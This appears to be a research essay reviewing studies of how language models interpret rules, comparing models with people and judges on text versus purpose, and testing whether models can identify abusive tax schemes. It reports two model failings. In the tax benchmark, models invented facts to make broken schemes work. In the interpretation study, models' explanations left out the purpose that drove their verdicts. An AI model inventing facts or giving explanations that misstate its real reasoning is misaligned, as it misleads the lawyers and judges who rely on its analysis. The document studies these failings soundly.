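Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, studied what to do when the evidence conflicts, as when a statute's purpose clause points to one aim and its penalties to another. Multiplying the likelihoods works badly because each source makes the other's favored aim very improbable, so an aim that neither supports can come out as most probable if neither excludes it firmly enough. They prefer to spread the probability over a wider range of aims. In their example, Alice has told her assistant to book the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. The assistant should treat all four as possible choices and check with her before booking. The researchers tested several ways of spreading the probability in a toy environment,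 and with all of them, more caution made the system less useful. A system that trusts whatever its sources agree on can act more often, but it will be confidently wrong when both sources share a mistake.

When a rule's text leaves its purpose unclear, the best remedy is often to ask whoever wrote it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems based on inverse reward design that question the user about the situations where they are most uncertain. An AI agent booking a restaurant table can phone its user to ask, but a judge cannot ask the Parliament of 1990 what it thinks about cloning. Revolutionary France told its courts to refer doubts about a statute to the legislature, but abandoned the system within a few decades.

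The British embryo statute fits the theory. In 1990 an aim of controlling fertilised embryos and an aim of controlling all live embryos would have led to the same definition, since every embryo anyone expected came from fertilisation. But it is unclear which decision is the cautious one. For a scientist, caution means applying for a licence, while for a criminal court it usually means acquitting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a similar problem, because planning for the worst case requires a baseline for measuring losses. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. They got better results by using the robot's typical behaviour on the original maps as the baseline, but expected the best choice to vary with the situation. A court has no equivalent of staying at the starting position, because refusing to extend the statute also decides the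 case.

### Inferring aims from tax proposals

No published study seems to have applied inverse reward design to the words of a statute. The closest work comes from economists, who since the 1970s have inferred governments' aims from their tax systems, a method they call the inverse-optimum approach. Isaak and Jessen (2023) explain in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* that if a tax system is the best one by the government's own standards, the cost of giving a group one more euro must equal the value the government places on it. For example, if giving low earners €1 costs the treasury €1.30 because some of them then work less and pay less tax, such a government must value that euro at €1.30.

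*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) infers how much weight four parties gave to each income group from their tax proposals in the 2002 Dutch election. The parties had given a government research bureau enough detail to calculate the effects on every group. As one would expect, left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than right-wing parties did. But every party, including the socialists, gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and the weight on the richest was slightly below zero, as if the parties would have welcomed their losing money even if nobody else gained. All four sets of weights were close to those implied by the existing tax system.

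Jacobs and colleagues call these "political weights" rather than the parties' ideals, because the weights include the wish to win votes and join a coalition. They think politics explains the oddities. An inference from a statute's text would likewise recover whatever made its authors choose that text, including electoral tactics and reluctance to change the previous law.

A rule can also reflect mistaken beliefs. The negative weights on the rich disappear if high earners respond less to taxes than the researchers assumed. A party that appears to dislike the rich may only have thought that they would keep earning regardless of the tax. Similarly, a host who believes that mud comes in only on shoes will write "No shoes" to keep the floor clean, and a guest who doesn't know the host believes this will underestimate how much the host cares about mud.

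The economists could calculate what each tax proposal would do to each group, but most interpreters have no such figures. For the embryo statute, nobody has calculated how well "where fertilisation is complete" would have served each possible aim, compared with the wordings Parliament did not use. A model would have to estimate this, and its posterior could be no better than those estimates.

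## Whether models weigh text and purpose as people and judges do

Someone who knows a rule's words and its purpose still has to decide how much weight to give each when the two conflict. Researchers have measured how ordinary people do this, and some have since given similar problems to models and judges.

### How people judge

Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues surveyed people at 15 field sites in different cultures about which acts break a rule (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, 2022). People generally relied more on the letter of the rule than on its spirit. The strength of this preference varied markedly between sites, because people's moral views of an act affected their verdicts more in some cultures than in others. Legal experts set their moral views aside more than laypeople did, so they followed the letter more closely.

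The paper's studies had 5,495 participants in all, and one study suggests a reason for this literalism. Pairs of players had an incentive to give the same answer without talking to each other, and this pushed them towards the literal meaning, since people can agree that a guide dog is a dog even if they disagree about whether it is a nuisance.

Time to think also changes how people weigh text and purpose. In a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and others, whose figures Nunes and colleagues report, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. Breaking a rule's words raised the share of "broke the rule" verdicts by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay, while defeating its purpose raised the share by about 39 points under time pressure and 24 after the delay. One explanation is that people's first reaction is partly moral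 and that they suppress it when they have time to think.

### Thirteen models and four rules

Language models have given answers similar to people's for some years. Murthy and others reported in 2023 that models were about as good as people at distinguishing someone who breaks a rule from someone who exploits a loophole in it. But the stories used in such tests were often already online, so the models might have been repeating what they had read.

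Nunes and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in the first of five experiments, which together covered 13 models. They used the restaurant's notice and rules against vehicles in a park, shoes in a flat and shooting wild animals. For each rule, they used stories in which a character broke its wording, its purpose, both or neither. They wrote new stories to match the published ones, replacing a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot, for example. They gave both sets to 115 people and to four models whose training data ended by May 2024, before the new stories existed.

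People and models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule. Violating the rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the old stories and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones.

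People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, and so did every model, by a larger margin. The researchers had predicted no change in the weight of text and purpose. The models can't have copied this shift from published answers, because there were none.

The second experiment used four smaller and more recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Text and purpose still affected the answers in the expected direction in every version. The median correlation across versions between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

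That correlation is limited evidence that a model weighs purpose as people do. Suppose people's average ratings are 6 for the noisy dog, 4.5 for the guide dog, 3 for the parrot and 1.5 for the guest with no animal. A model that ignored purpose and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1 would still have a correlation of 0.89 with them. The effect of purpose on the ratings is better evidence, as are the answers when text and purpose conflict.

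Those answers differed a good deal between models. A third experiment asked for yes-or-no verdicts on whether a character had broken a rule. When the character had violated only the rule's text, Claude 3 Opus answered yes in 89% or 98% of cases, depending on the instructions. When the character had defeated only the rule's purpose, it answered yes in 18% or 24%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures were 54% and 70% for text alone, and 46% and 49% for purpose alone. Both models responded to text and purpose, but Claude 3 Opus was close to textualist, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the two nearly equal weight.

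Each case has two figures because the researchers told the models either that they had only 4 seconds or that they must reflect for 15. The instruction was irrelevant, since each model gave a one-number answer and took the same time either way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it, as a competent reader in their position should. All four of the smaller models, tested in a fourth experiment, reacted to it. Two reacted just as people had in the published study, which looks like imitation. The other two gave purpose more weight when told to reflect, which people had not done. These reactions depended heavily on the exact instructions, unlike the effects of text and purpose.

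### Longer reasoning and less disagreement

Some recent models can reason before they answer, and users can often choose how much. In the fifth experiment, five such models judged the same kind of story at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Most showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect on the verdict of violating a rule's text fell from 79 percentage points at the low setting to 69 at the high one. GPT-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights, also shifted towards purpose when it reasoned for longer, whereas people who had more time shifted towards the text.

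Nunes and colleagues also examined a small sample of the models' written explanations. These tended to rely on the text even when a character had defeated only the rule's purpose, and they seldom mentioned that purpose. A model's verdict can therefore depend on a purpose that its explanation leaves out, although the sample was too small to show how often this happens.

The models' answers also varied less than people's did. The researchers had tried to prevent this by adjusting each model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, to best reproduce the spread of people's answers to the old stories. Even so, the average standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.16 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. For Gemini and Llama it was about 0.7, which was not reliably different from people's. If half of the public would excuse the guide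 dog and half would not, a model that gives nearly the same answer 240 times makes a contested case look settled.

The researchers also had to discard many answers, particularly from Gemini 3 Flash in the second experiment, where only about 61% of its possible ratings were usable. Models that follow instructions badly may also judge rules differently, so the remaining answers could make the models look slightly better than they are.

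### Models in the role of a judge

Models have behaved less like humans in experiments that ask them to decide a case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

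Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The students in the original experiment had behaved the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, and rewriting its instructions in several ways did not make it act more like a judge.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 with an experiment that two other scholars had run on 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim about a car accident. A judge in Wyoming had to follow a rule that applied the law of the place of the accident. A judge in South Dakota had to follow a standard that favoured the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. If two Kansans crashed in Nebraska, the Wyoming judge should have applied Nebraska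 law and the South Dakota judge Kansas law.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech technology magazine, reports how often each decision-maker reached the legally correct answer.

| Decision-maker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
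| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

With two possible answers, the judges did about as well as a coin toss. But a judge who preferred the law of the place of the accident in a South Dakota case may have been using the discretion a standard allows, so some of the 48% may not be mistakes. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score 50%, because it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the original design makes the judges' answers harder to interpret. The Wyoming and South Dakota versions differed both in whether the law was a rule or a standard and in which state's law they favoured, and judges may simply have preferred one result.

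In this experiment, sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges. The result is good evidence that the newest models apply a clear legal doctrine consistently, but it does not replicate the earlier finding that judges respond to sympathy and models don't.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against justice in the particular case. The models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or providing precedents affected people's decisions but made little difference to the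 models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers prompted them to consider sympathy for a party or asked them to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

### Sympathy, justice and purpose

Nunes and colleagues found that models weigh text and purpose together, whereas Posner and Saran, like Katz and Zamir, found that models stick to the law. These findings can both be right. The choice of models cannot fully explain the different results, because GPT-4o was tested in the restaurant experiment, the war crimes appeal and Katz and Zamir's study. A more important reason is that the experiments put different things in conflict with the text.

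Suppose a statute gives people a year to sue so that defendants know when they can safely throw away their records. A recently widowed claimant sues a week late. During the year, the defendant had written to her that he was keeping all his records for her claim. Her bereavement is a reason for sympathy, while the letter is a reason to think that her lateness does not defeat the deadline's purpose. A purposivist judge might excuse her because of the letter but should not excuse her because of her bereavement. A model that ignored her bereavement but responded to the letter would look like a formalist in the war crimes experiment, even though it could be using the purpose of the deadline. An experiment that varied the letter and the bereavement separately would show which of the two a model responds to.

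The instructions also differed. Nunes and colleagues asked whether the character "broke the rule", which leaves open whether a rule includes its purpose. Katz and Zamir told models either to follow the law or to decide by justice. Textualists and purposivists disagree about what following the law requires, so a model told only to follow the law has to choose between their views. It might well follow the wording, since that is the more obvious reading of the instruction. People's answers also depend on their task, as the coordination game showed.

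In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner offered another explanation of the models' formalism. He argued that models learn law's "official story" from judicial opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind judges' decisions. This would explain why a model ignores sympathy, since judges seldom write that they liked the defendant. But it would not explain why a model ignored purpose, because judges often write about purpose, as Justice Breyer did in *Arlington*, and models can recognise such passages reasonably well. If Posner is right, a model trained on opinions should learn to use purpose about as much as judges say they do.

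It is also uncertain which people models should be compared with. The 115 people in Nunes and colleagues' experiment were laypeople recruited online. According to Hannikainen and colleagues, legal experts rely on a rule's wording more than laypeople do, so a model that matched laypeople would be too willing to follow a rule's spirit by lawyers' standards. Yet the federal judges in the war crimes experiment were swayed by sympathy when students were not. Experts may keep to the words when asked whether a rule was broken but become more flexible when they have to decide what happens to a person. Posner treats the students' resemblance to the models as a warning, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His question is about deciding cases, so it does not rule out reading the rule literally.

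### Being given a purpose and finding one

None of these experiments asked a model to work out a rule's purpose. The restaurant stories state the notice's purpose and describe the parrot as "squawking", so a model only needs to know that squawking disturbs people. A program that only matched words would lack this ability.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that models can use the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. They are replying to scholars who thought machines could not notice new features of a case that people would find relevant, and their results support this reply for short stories. But a real case file may mention the decisive fact only once in 400 pages, without the vivid wording that makes it easy to notice in a story.

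Changing the stated purpose would make even the test of applying one harder. The current purposes all fit common sense, so a model might excuse a guide dog because people generally approve of guide dogs. Suppose the notice existed to protect diners with dog allergies. The guide dog would then defeat the purpose and the parrot would not. A model that applied that purpose would change its verdicts on both, while a model that relied on ordinary attitudes would keep them. This is worth checking because people's moral views of an act affect their verdicts too.

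To test whether a model can find a rule's purpose, researchers must leave the purpose unstated and give the model other evidence of it. They could show one copy the notice beside a sign asking customers to silence their phones, and another copy the notice beside a sign about food hygiene. The first copy should treat the parrot's noise as a problem. The second should treat a silent cat that sheds hair near the kitchen as a bigger problem than the parrot. If both copies gave the same answers about the cat and the parrot, they would be relying on the usual purpose of such notices instead of finding the purpose of this one.

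The same approach would work for statutes. Researchers could ask a model about disputed cases twice, once with a statement of the law's purpose written by experienced lawyers and once with only the text and the surrounding law. If it agreed with the lawyers on 90 of 100 cases with the statement and 70 without it, the difference would estimate how much worse the model does when it has to find the purpose itself. Tax law would be a harder test, because advisers design schemes to look as if they serve a deduction's purpose.

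### Rewording the question

A model's judgment is of little use if it changes whenever somebody rephrases the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 138 disputes about insurance contracts. One dispute was over whether a driver's coverage for car accessories included a GPS device damaged in an accident. The paper responds to judges such as Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court, who had consulted AI models about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy.

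The researchers asked 15 models whether the contract covered each loss, in nine versions of the question. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or reversed the order of two options. Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, with a statement that the policyholder was or was not covered. These small changes could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same disputes, and only for some models and some versions of the question. The researchers warn that a party to a lawsuit could look for the wording that favours its side.

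One defense of using models in court, cited in *Prompting from the bench*, is that they need only be harder to misuse than dictionaries and other existing tools. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which argues against judges' use of models for interpretation, describes proponents as thinking that models are already "good enough" for judges to consider trusting their help in actual cases. Newsom later described models as an auxiliary to traditional tools. A judge could also ask the question in many forms and report how often the answer changed, which would at least show her when to ignore the answer.

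The test was also harsh in some respects. Questions such as whether one disagrees that a man is not covered confuse people too, but the human participants answered only the plain version. The researchers used the probabilities of each model's first word, which gave it no chance to reason. They tested GPT-4 and fourteen models with openly available weights, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. It also concerned the ordinary meaning of words, not the purposes of rules.

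Nunes and colleagues found much more stability when they varied the instructions and reversed the scale, but their stories were easier. There is little doubt that a noisy dog breaks a restaurant's ban on dogs, while an insurer and a policyholder may both have a reasonable reading of "accessory". The wording also changed the size of the effects, though not their direction. A shift of half a point on a seven-point scale hardly matters for the noisy dog, but it could reverse the verdict on the guide dog.

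### The better advocate

Judges also hear arguments, and lawyers on opposite sides often argue from text and from purpose. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's decision depends on who is arguing. They used 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, assuming that cases that divide appeal judges are hard. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty models, or versions of models with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

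The advocates argued randomly assigned sides. If the judging models had decided purely on the facts and the law, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judging model. In the pair of advocates with the widest gap, the stronger won 63% to 90% of the time. Large commercial models were less susceptible than most, with the stronger advocate in that pair winning 66% to 79% of the time.

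Some persuadability is desirable, as Suttle and Lillis stress, since a judge who cannot change her mind does not give the parties a fair hearing. A low score can also reflect a flaw in the model. A model that always favoured whichever argument came first would score as completely unpersuadable, and further tests suggested that some models scored low because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Arguments should also win more often when they raise points that the other side missed. To check whether this explained the stronger advocates' success, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the real case's arguments in half of the tests. The gap between strong and weak advocates hardly changed, so the stronger ones probably won partly because of how they presented their points.

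Suttle and Lillis's method could test how consistently a model weighs text against purpose, though they did not use it to set textualist arguments against purposive ones. In a test using *Arlington*, one advocate would argue from the words "attorneys' fees" and the other from the aim of guaranteeing disabled children a good education. The advocates would then switch sides and argue the case again. If the parents won only when the stronger advocate represented them, the model would not be weighing the statute's purpose consistently.

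## Whether models can tell abusive tax schemes from legitimate planning

Clients pay tax advisers to find transactions that satisfy a statute's words and cut the tax bill, so tax law regularly produces conduct that obeys the text but may defeat its purpose. Many countries give their courts special tests for such conduct. In Canada, a court must work out the purpose of a provision before it can call a scheme abusive. Unlike the restaurant stories, a Canadian ruling therefore includes a purpose that judges had to find for themselves and a reasoned verdict on whether real conduct defeated it.

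### How courts define abuse

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory's company owned valuable shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead it transferred them to a new company, which dissolved within days and passed the shares to her. The tax statute gave favourable treatment to "reorganizations" and defined the word broadly enough to cover these steps. The US Supreme Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but asked whether what Gregory had done was "the thing which the statute intended". It found that no business had really been reorganised, so she owed the tax.

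Preng, Webber and Vasquez, in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, trace the American economic substance doctrine to this case. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it.

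Both conditions concern the taxpayer's situation. The statute's purpose matters mainly in deciding whether the doctrine is relevant. Suppose an investor builds wind turbines that would lose money without a tax credit. The credit is her only financial reason to build them, but Congress created it to get turbines built. Congressional staff explained in 2010 that the doctrine was not meant to take away such benefits. The Tax Court held in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) that relevance is a separate question from the two conditions (National Law Review, *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*, 2025).

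Following the tax code to the letter does not protect a taxpayer once the economic substance doctrine applies. In *Liberty Global v. United States* (April 2026), a federal appeals court disregarded earnings that a company had manufactured through a plan codenamed "Project Soy", and denied the large deduction that depended on them. *The Tenth Circuit Codifies the Reach of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (Current Federal Tax Developments) calls the ruling a warning to advisers who rely on mechanical compliance.

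British courts reach similar results mostly by interpretation. In *Ramsay* (1981), a company had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a tax loss and a matching tax-free gain, leaving it about where it started. The House of Lords looked at the pre-planned steps as a whole and found no real loss. Later judges explained *Ramsay* as ordinary purposive interpretation, in which a court reads the provision in light of its purpose and asks whether it applies to the facts viewed realistically. In 2013, Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule for arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Courts consider the principles and policy behind the tax provisions when applying it.

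Canada's general anti-avoidance rule dates from 1988. A court asks whether there was a tax benefit, whether getting it was one of the main purposes of a transaction, and whether the result abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on. To answer the last question, the judges must identify the "object, spirit and purpose" of those provisions. The government has to prove abuse, and the abuse must be clear. Before Parliament widened the rule in 2024, the tax benefit had to be the transaction's primary purpose.

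### The empty company in *Deans Knight*

Canadian companies can set a business loss from one year against profits in a later year. If someone acquires control of the company, section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act stops it from using its old losses unless it continues the same or a similar business. Courts had long held that "control" means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research company, had about $90 million of unused losses, research deductions and tax credits but no profits to use them against. Under an agreement with an investment firm called Matco, it moved its assets and debts elsewhere, leaving a company that had little except these tax benefits. Matco got the right to most of the company's value but a minority of its votes, along with a contractual veto over almost everything the company did. Matco then found it a new business,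 investing in high-yield debt. The company changed its name to Deans Knight, raised money from the public, and used most of the old deductions to shelter its profits from 2009 to 2012.

Everyone agreed that nobody had acquired control, so the company had complied with the words. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), seven of the eight judges who decided the case found the scheme abusive all the same. Justice Rowe's majority opinion found the purpose of section 111(5) from three kinds of evidence:

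- **The text** denied the losses only when both the controlling owners and the business had changed, which suggested a concern with continuity.
- **The rest of the Act** taxed each person on their own income, and let only the taxpayer who had suffered a loss deduct it.
- **The legislative history** included a 1963 speech in which the finance minister complained of people "trafficking in the shares of companies" that had closed but still had losses to use.

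Rowe concluded that the section existed to prevent unrelated parties from acquiring a company and using its old losses against income from a different business, for the benefit of new shareholders. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its tax history connected it to the drug company. Matco obtained by contract what a majority shareholder would normally get by voting. So the scheme achieved what Parliament wanted to prevent.

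Rowe distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. The lower courts had tried to state the purpose of section 111(5) in terms of control, which one called "effective" and the other "actual". Rowe thought this only replaced one legal test with another. A test based on voting shares gives certainty to ordinary businesses, he wrote, but it does not explain why Parliament cared who controlled a company.

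Justice Côté, dissenting, thought the means Parliament chose were part of the provision's purpose. She read section 111(5) as restricting the use of losses only when someone had acquired voting control, which Matco had not. Parliament used a looser test of control elsewhere in the same Act, so it could have used one here. She argued that when lawmakers leave a foreseeable gap, they probably meant to leave it. She also accepted the trial judge's finding that the company had remained free to refuse Matco's proposal, whereas Rowe thought this freedom was illusory.

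This is the level-of-generality problem again. Smith's remedy for the absinthe law, including the legislators' chosen means in the purpose, would protect Deans Knight if a court applied it strictly to section 111(5). The 1963 speech supports the majority, because the minister described a very similar outcome and said that Parliament had never intended it. Côté's argument about foreseeable gaps is still a good one in other cases. In *Alta Energy* (2021), the same court refused to apply the anti-avoidance rule to a company that had used a tax treaty with Luxembourg, because the evidence showed that Canada had knowingly accepted such arrangements to attract investment. A model trained on both rulings would have to learn that the cases differed in the evidence of what the government had accepted, not in how artificial the schemes were.

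### The Shelter Check proposal

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) was the first proposal for using language models in this field. It described software that would check a draft tax law or judgment against all existing tax law and report any new way of saving tax that the draft created, so that lawmakers could close the gap before anyone used it. The models would not have to tell legitimate planning from abuse.

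Blair-Stanek and colleagues define planning as a strategy a court would uphold and avoidance as one it would reject. They want the software to report both because both cost the treasury money. Their example of planning is *Summa Holdings*, in which business owners combined a tax break for exporters with one for retirement savings. Congress had passed the two laws more than twenty years apart and had probably never considered the combination, but an appeals court allowed it because Congress had enacted both.

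Whether a scheme defeats a rule's purpose is a separate question from whether a court will uphold it. A purposivist might think the owners in *Summa Holdings* abused the retirement law and still correctly predict that they would win, so anyone testing a model must choose which question to ask.

### Thirty-six schemes in a form that models can read

Three years later the same scholars tested whether models could do parts of this work. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), published in the proceedings of a leading AI conference in March 2026, uses a dataset of 36 American tax-saving schemes. Of these, 29 come from the tax authority's public list of transactions that taxpayers must report, four from court cases, two from known flaws in the 2017 tax law, and one from an official news release. The public sources omit the details needed to copy a scheme,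 so a tax lawyer had to reconstruct them, spending at least nine hours on each scheme.

Each entry contains:

- the relevant passages of statutes, regulations, treaties and court decisions;
- the facts that a taxpayer would need to start from;
- the taxpayer's goals, such as creating an artificial deduction;
- the steps of the scheme, of which there are 4.3 on average;
- a numbered legal analysis of why the steps arguably achieve the goals;
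- an altered step that makes the scheme fail.

The researchers asked models two versions of each question, one about whether a conclusion was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could reasonably argue for it, and one about whether it was "correct". Viability is close to the standard that protects American taxpayers from some penalties if they disclose a scheme. Many real schemes are viable but incorrect, and taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited.

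The table shows how often each model answered yes. Llama 3.3 is a weaker model that the researchers included for comparison, and the other three reason before they answer.

| Question | Number of items | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step of the legal analysis viable? | 193 | 193 | 193 | 185 | 192 |
| Is it correct? | 193 | 166 | 170 | 157 | 178 |
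| Is it viable that the scheme meets its goals, given the lawyer's analysis? | 36 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Is it correct, given the analysis? | 36 | 29 | 33 | 27 | 33 |
| Is it viable, without the analysis? | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Is it correct, without the analysis? | 36 | 26 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Is it viable that the altered scheme meets its goals? | 36 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Is it correct for the altered scheme? | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

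The models did worst on the altered schemes. No expert would call any of these schemes viable, but o3 accepted a third of them and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than half. In early trials, the models had invented facts that would make a broken scheme work, so the researchers kept rewriting the altered steps until none of the three reasoning models labelled any altered scheme correct. The three zeros in the last row therefore result from how the researchers built the test and don't measure the models' skill. The high scores for viable steps of analysis also result from how the test was built, because the researchers had revised the analysis to meet the models' valid objections.

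If a model tends to agree that schemes work, experts using it in a search would have to check many false alarms. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 schemes, of which 20 work. At o3's rates, a model would approve about 19 of the 20 and about 327 of the other 980, so an expert would have to read nearly 350 schemes to find 19. In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues thought false alarms less dangerous than missed schemes, because lawyers are good at judging whether a scheme is plausible. False alarms are less dangerous when the search covers one new statute, but probably not when it covers all existing law. Even in a simplified example of that larger search, they counted almost five billion pairs of authorities.

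### Filling gaps and inventing schemes

The researchers also removed one step from a scheme and asked models to supply it. They had o3 grade all the answers, including its own, from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer had the same meaning as the missing step. On a separate set of answers, grades from an older model, o1, had a correlation of 0.89 with an expert's. This is good evidence that models can do this kind of grading, but o3 may still have favoured its own answers. At best, the models got full marks on slightly more than half of 144 steps. Public descriptions of these schemes were almost certainly in their training data, so the modest scores suggest the models had not just memorised the details.

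In the hardest task, two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to invent a whole scheme from only the law, the starting facts and the goals. An expert gave a 3 to any scheme that worked legally under the supplied authorities, met the goals and made commercial sense. O1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. Models were poor at grading these schemes. Their grades correlated with the expert's at 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, which never gave a 0.

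One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, as the researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier version. It belongs to a familiar type, in which a taxpayer takes most of a loss on offsetting investments while other people take most of the matching gain. The model started from the law and goals of a known scheme, so the new scheme is better evidence that it can recombine legal rules than that it can spot an opportunity without guidance.

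This scheme also shows the main limit of the tests, which is that a high grade doesn't mean a scheme would hold up in court. The expert had given it a 3, the highest grade, but in a November 2025 article, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers described it as "probably a loser in court". The grade measured only whether the scheme achieved the taxpayer's goals under a selection of legal texts. A court would also ask whether it had economic substance, or whether Congress could have wanted the result.

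No test required the models to judge whether a scheme defeats the statute's aim, and the dataset has no label for this. Some scores are therefore hard to interpret. o3 classified 26 of the original schemes as correctly meeting their goals and Gemini classified 31, but neither result is clearly better. The tax authority regards most of these schemes as avoidance, so a model that answered no because a court would strike a scheme down might understand tax law best. The models answered yes less often when asked whether a conclusion was correct than when asked whether it was viable, so they have some grasp of the difference between an arguable position and a sound one. They need this to recognise abuse, but it does not show that they can.

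No results with newer models on this dataset appear to have been published as of October 2026. One reason is that the researchers have released only five of the 36 schemes, to keep the rest out of training data and away from people who sell tax schemes. They share the others with American tax officials and approved researchers. Recent tests elsewhere measure general knowledge of tax:

- *SteuerLLM* (2026) found that most general-purpose open models scored below 25% on German tax law exams, and that a specialised model reached 28%.
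- *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice with about 7,300 examples, and Chinese models did better on local terms and policies.
- *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) concerns contradictions in the answers of tax reasoning systems, and the earlier work on tax that it reviews is about applying rules accurately.

### Simulated companies that search for low taxes

A program can also search for schemes if somebody first translates the law into computer code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated about a dozen legal sources on company formation, licensing and tax in the United States, the EU, Britain and Bermuda. Their simulated multinational began as an American company with one patent. It could create subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer ownership, and the program calculated the company's after-tax profit under each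 structure tried.

The simulated companies earned the same revenue from customers whichever structure they chose. Their after-tax profits clustered at distinct levels, whereas they would have been nearly equal if tax law were neutral between structures. The most profitable group relied unusually heavily on two Dutch provisions. A second program looked for rules that described the most profitable structures. Its output outlined the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to move profits through Ireland and the Netherlands to a tax haven.

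About five in six of the structures that these rules flagged were in the high-profit group. Judging by the overall score that Fratrič and colleagues report, the rules found only about two thirds of that group, although the paper labels that figure as something else. More importantly, the researchers chose the relevant laws knowing which scheme they were looking for, so the experiment shows that a search can recover a known scheme once people have supplied the right laws.

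The system labelled a structure as avoidance if its profit was above a threshold, so it did not need to know the purpose of any provision. This is a reasonable way to choose what a human should examine, but it cannot distinguish abuse from legitimate planning. It would flag a company that earns a large tax credit by building a laboratory where the government wanted one, and it would miss a small abusive scheme. The researchers leave changes in the law to human policymakers and suggest concentrating on the most severe cases.

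The other obstacle was translating law into code. Language models, even large ones, were too unreliable at coding simple legal conditions, so people had to write the rules. Human coders can also build an interpretation of the law into the program without noticing. For example, someone who encoded section 111(5) using only voting shares would have decided *Deans Knight* for the taxpayer before the search began.

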